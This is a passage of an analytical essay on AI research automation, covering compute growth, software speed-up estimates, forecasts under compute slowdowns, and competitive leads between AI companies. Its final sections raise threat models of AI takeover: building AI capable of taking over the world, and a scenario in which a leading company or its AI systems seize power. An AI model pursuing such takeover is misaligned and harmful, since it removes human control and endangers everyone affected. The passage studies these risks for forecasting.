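Davidson had worked through a similar calculation in the comments beneath Greenblatt's note. His first attempt counted a doubling of compute as a doubling of labour. Another participant called this extremely conservative, because the company would also train smarter models, and asked whether extra experiments should have a feedback loop of their own. Davidson replied that twice as many experiments would lead to 0.7 doublings of software. The better software would add AI researchers but no chips for experiments, so the extra experiments wouldn't have their own feedback loop.

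His revised estimate was a software speed-up of 4.5 and an overall speed-up of a bit under 3. He assumed that labour and compute grew equally fast before automation, and that labour grew twice as fast afterwards. With equal weights on the two, research inputs then grow 1.5 times as fast as before. His αr was about 0.67, so feedback tripled this to 4.5. Lowering αr to 0.5 reduced the software speed-up to 3 and the overall speed-up to 2.

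The answer depends most on αr, especially when αr is close to 1. The table varies r and keeps the other round numbers from the previous calculation. A γ of 2 would mean that each doubling of compute is equivalent to two doublings of labour, because the models get smarter as well as more numerous.

| αr | Software speed-up, γ = 1 | Overall speed-up, γ = 1 | Software speed-up, γ = 2 | Overall speed-up, γ = 2 |
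|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 13 | 7.2 | 20 | 10.5 |

Doubling γ multiplies the software speed-up by 1.5 in every row. Raising αr from 0.6 to 0.9 multiplies it by four, and a change of that size is well within the uncertainty in published estimates of r. The growth rates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, with two thirds of the weight on compute, imply an αr of only about 0.3. With those figures and a γ of 1, automation makes software progress about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast.

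The calculator also keeps α constant. One of Greenblatt's readers preferred the AI Futures Model because it instead allows a shortage of experiments to slow research. If labour and compute are complements, α falls as AI researchers multiply faster than the chips for their experiments. The feedback then fades, and software growth approaches r × gC. With the round numbers, that is 2.4 doublings a year, only 1.3 times the pace before automation.

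### From the first year to the long run

The calculator gives the pace that research eventually settles into. Research can be much faster than that just after automation because of the one-time gain in labour. The next table starts with Davidson and Houlden's eightfold speed-up and uses the same round numbers, with a parallelisation exponent λ of 0.6. Every row except the last shows the pace of software progress relative to the years before automation.

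| Time since automation | Compute grows fourfold a year | Compute grows twofold a year | Compute stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| One year | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Two years | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Five years | 3.4 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Long run | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0 |
| *Overall progress in the first year* | *3.3 years* | *2.7 years* | *2.2 years* |

In the first year after automation, growth in compute matters less than the sudden gain in labour. A company with no new chips still makes 2.2 years of progress that year. After five years, though, it advances more slowly than it did with human researchers and growing compute. A company whose chips kept multiplying fourfold still advances more than three times as fast as it did before automation.

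The long run resembles economic models of growing populations, in which a growing number of researchers offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares gains in efficiency to population growth for AI researchers. More chips also increase the number of AI researchers. Without either, that number stays fixed, and software can't keep improving at a constant percentage rate.

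### Whether growing compute makes an explosion likelier

Analyses of a software intelligence explosion usually hold compute fixed. It is tempting to add that an explosion must be even likelier in reality, because compute is growing. Steady growth doesn't support that conclusion. Effective compute is a product, so the growth rates of its two parts add up:

growth of effective compute = growth of physical compute + growth of software efficiency

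An explosion requires the total growth rate to keep rising. If compute grows fourfold every year, it adds a constant two doublings a year to total growth, which makes progress faster but doesn't make the growth rate keep rising. Any lasting rise has to come from software, and software alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) multiplies compute by software efficiency to get AI labour and puts the result into the Jones model. Compute then affects the speed of research, but the condition for an explosion is still r > 1. The model then holds compute constant, assuming that software would improve much faster than compute would grow during an explosion. For example, if software efficiency doubled every month, even fourfold annual growth in compute would add only two doublings a year to software's twelve.

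More compute lets companies run more and larger experiments, which speeds up their search for the algorithms that start an explosion. This benefit doesn't change the threshold for an explosion, and the model already includes it as a faster pace of progress.

A better objection is that a real explosion would be finite, so the size of the acceleration matters more than whether it could continue forever. If labour and compute are complements, a fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on what even unlimited AI researchers can achieve. If compute grows fourfold a year, so does that ceiling. This growth can make a limited acceleration much larger, even though it can't sustain an endless one.

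Growing compute can also produce a temporary acceleration that looks like the start of an explosion. In the worked example, automation raises the long-run rate of software growth from 1.8 doublings a year to six. If automation arrived gradually, progress would speed up for years as software growth approached the new rate, and the company couldn't easily tell that the acceleration would end. To avoid this confusion, Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it would happen without growth in training compute, human labour or any other outside input.

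The distinction already matters for the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), whose author works at OpenAI, reports a criticism that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Even if METR is right that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, extra chips for experiments and for running AI assistants may have contributed. Chips for the assistants would make the distinction even harder to draw, because their contribution counts as help from AI but also depends on compute.

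### When AI speeds up chip production

Compute can contribute to an explosion if its growth rate keeps rising. That could happen if AI systems designed better chips, helped run the factories that make them, or earned money to buy more. The additional chips would run more AI systems, which could increase production again.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* uses human history to illustrate this kind of loop. More people could grow more food and had more ideas for growing it, so the population could increase further. According to Forethought's rough figures, the world's population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Each doubling was faster than the last even though it added twice as many people.

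A chip-production loop would probably be much slower than a software loop, because a company can use a better algorithm as soon as it has tested it, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build and equip. Greenblatt and Mallen therefore ask whether leading developers could build AI capable of taking over the world before AI had to increase compute production more than tenfold, which is a narrower question than whether a software explosion is possible.

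The financial part of the loop doesn't require AI in the factories. In one version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, better AI raises economic output, which funds more compute and data. They also warn that a shortage of power or capital, or slow growth in the wider economy, could limit how many chips companies can add. This loop can keep compute growing without making it grow ever faster, in which case the condition for a software explosion stays the same.

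### If compute growth slows

Greenblatt notes that compute may be growing more slowly by the time AI research is automated. If so, a threefold speed-up would multiply a slower pace of progress than today's. In the calculator, software growth after automation is proportional to gC, the growth rate of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, software does too in the long run. Before automation, growth in human staff softens the effect of a slowdown in compute, but AI staff depend on the same chips as the experiments.

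*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* reaches the same proportional relationship from an almost opposite starting point, in which better algorithms come from experiment compute alone and labour doesn't matter at all. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, who wrote it, assume that METR's time horizon depends on effective training compute. If training and experiment compute grow together, then

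growth of time horizon = h × (1 + r) × growth of compute

The 1 in the brackets represents larger training runs, and r represents the better algorithms that experiments produce. The constant h measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. Its estimated value is 0.454, so training on ten times the compute with the same algorithms makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

The forecast works only if h stays constant as models grow. The authors tested this within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, using 30 data points that span about a 10,000-fold range of training compute. A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for differences between families and benchmarks, though the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models.

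That levelling off could have come from how the models were trained. Meta, for instance, used the same amount of text for every size of Llama, so the largest version had little data for its size. When the authors adjusted for this, the share explained rose to 94.9%. They don't consider the evidence decisive, because it comes from only two model families and still shows some levelling off. Most of the horizons were also inferred from other benchmark scores. Only the Llama models were tested directly on METR's tests, and that testing was less careful than usual.

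The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending up to 2030, in which compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then slows. AI would reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would be delayed by seven years. Later milestones are delayed most because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If h falls as models grow, the delays get longer, and even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

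Adding human researchers changes the result only slightly. If OpenAI's staff keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That calculation gives labour a weight of 0.67, which is the weight Ho and Whitfill gave to compute. Swapping the weights back would bring the slowdown closer to 50%.

The dates are less reliable than the proportional relationship. The forecast extrapolates from a horizon that doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days. OpenAI's projection dates from September 2025, and companies' spending plans change quickly. The forecast also leaves out AI labour, which rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption, so it can't count as evidence against one.

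Delays are shorter in a model where better AI greatly speeds up research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that compute doubles every six months and sets the returns to compute, ε, at 0.5, so compute growth alone doubles research capacity every year. In its model, AI that beats top experts in every scientific field makes research ten times as fast as AI that has only automated coding, given the same compute. Getting from the automated coder to the top-expert AI takes 18 months, and the second half of the capability scale takes just the last three months.

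With the same formula, the transition takes about 22 months if compute doubles once a year, and 32 months if it stops growing at the start. Halving the growth of compute makes the transition only a quarter longer, because most of the acceleration comes from better AI researchers. However, the modelled transition involves only a small amount of progress, and the tenfold gain in research productivity is an assumption. A commenter on Greenblatt's note instead expected most of any speed-up from AI to disappear once compute growth slowed, because companies would use up the easy discoveries that larger experiments had made possible.

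### Who stays ahead

Today a company can make up for having fewer chips by hiring better researchers. Greenblatt expects this to change after full automation, when competing companies would have similar AI labour. Moderate leads should then become more stable and predictable, but a company could keep its lead in the long run only if it had more compute.

The calculator gives a rough estimate of how far ahead extra compute puts a company. If every company's compute grows fourfold a year, a company with twice as many chips as its rival has as many now as its rival will have in six months. In the long run, its software will also be six months ahead. With the round numbers and the λ of 0.6, a company with twice the chips but software a year behind would catch up in about 11 months. It would catch up sooner if companies copied each other's algorithms.

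But 11 months is a long time if AI progress is several times faster than today. Greenblatt thinks a company with a large software lead could probably turn it into a lead in compute before its rival caught up. Investors in the trailing company might press it to sell its chips to the leader, which could get more out of them. If the trailing company's managers resisted, the leader could offer them money or a share of power. In the most extreme case, the leading company or its AI systems would take over the world, and rivals would no longer be protected by having their own chips.
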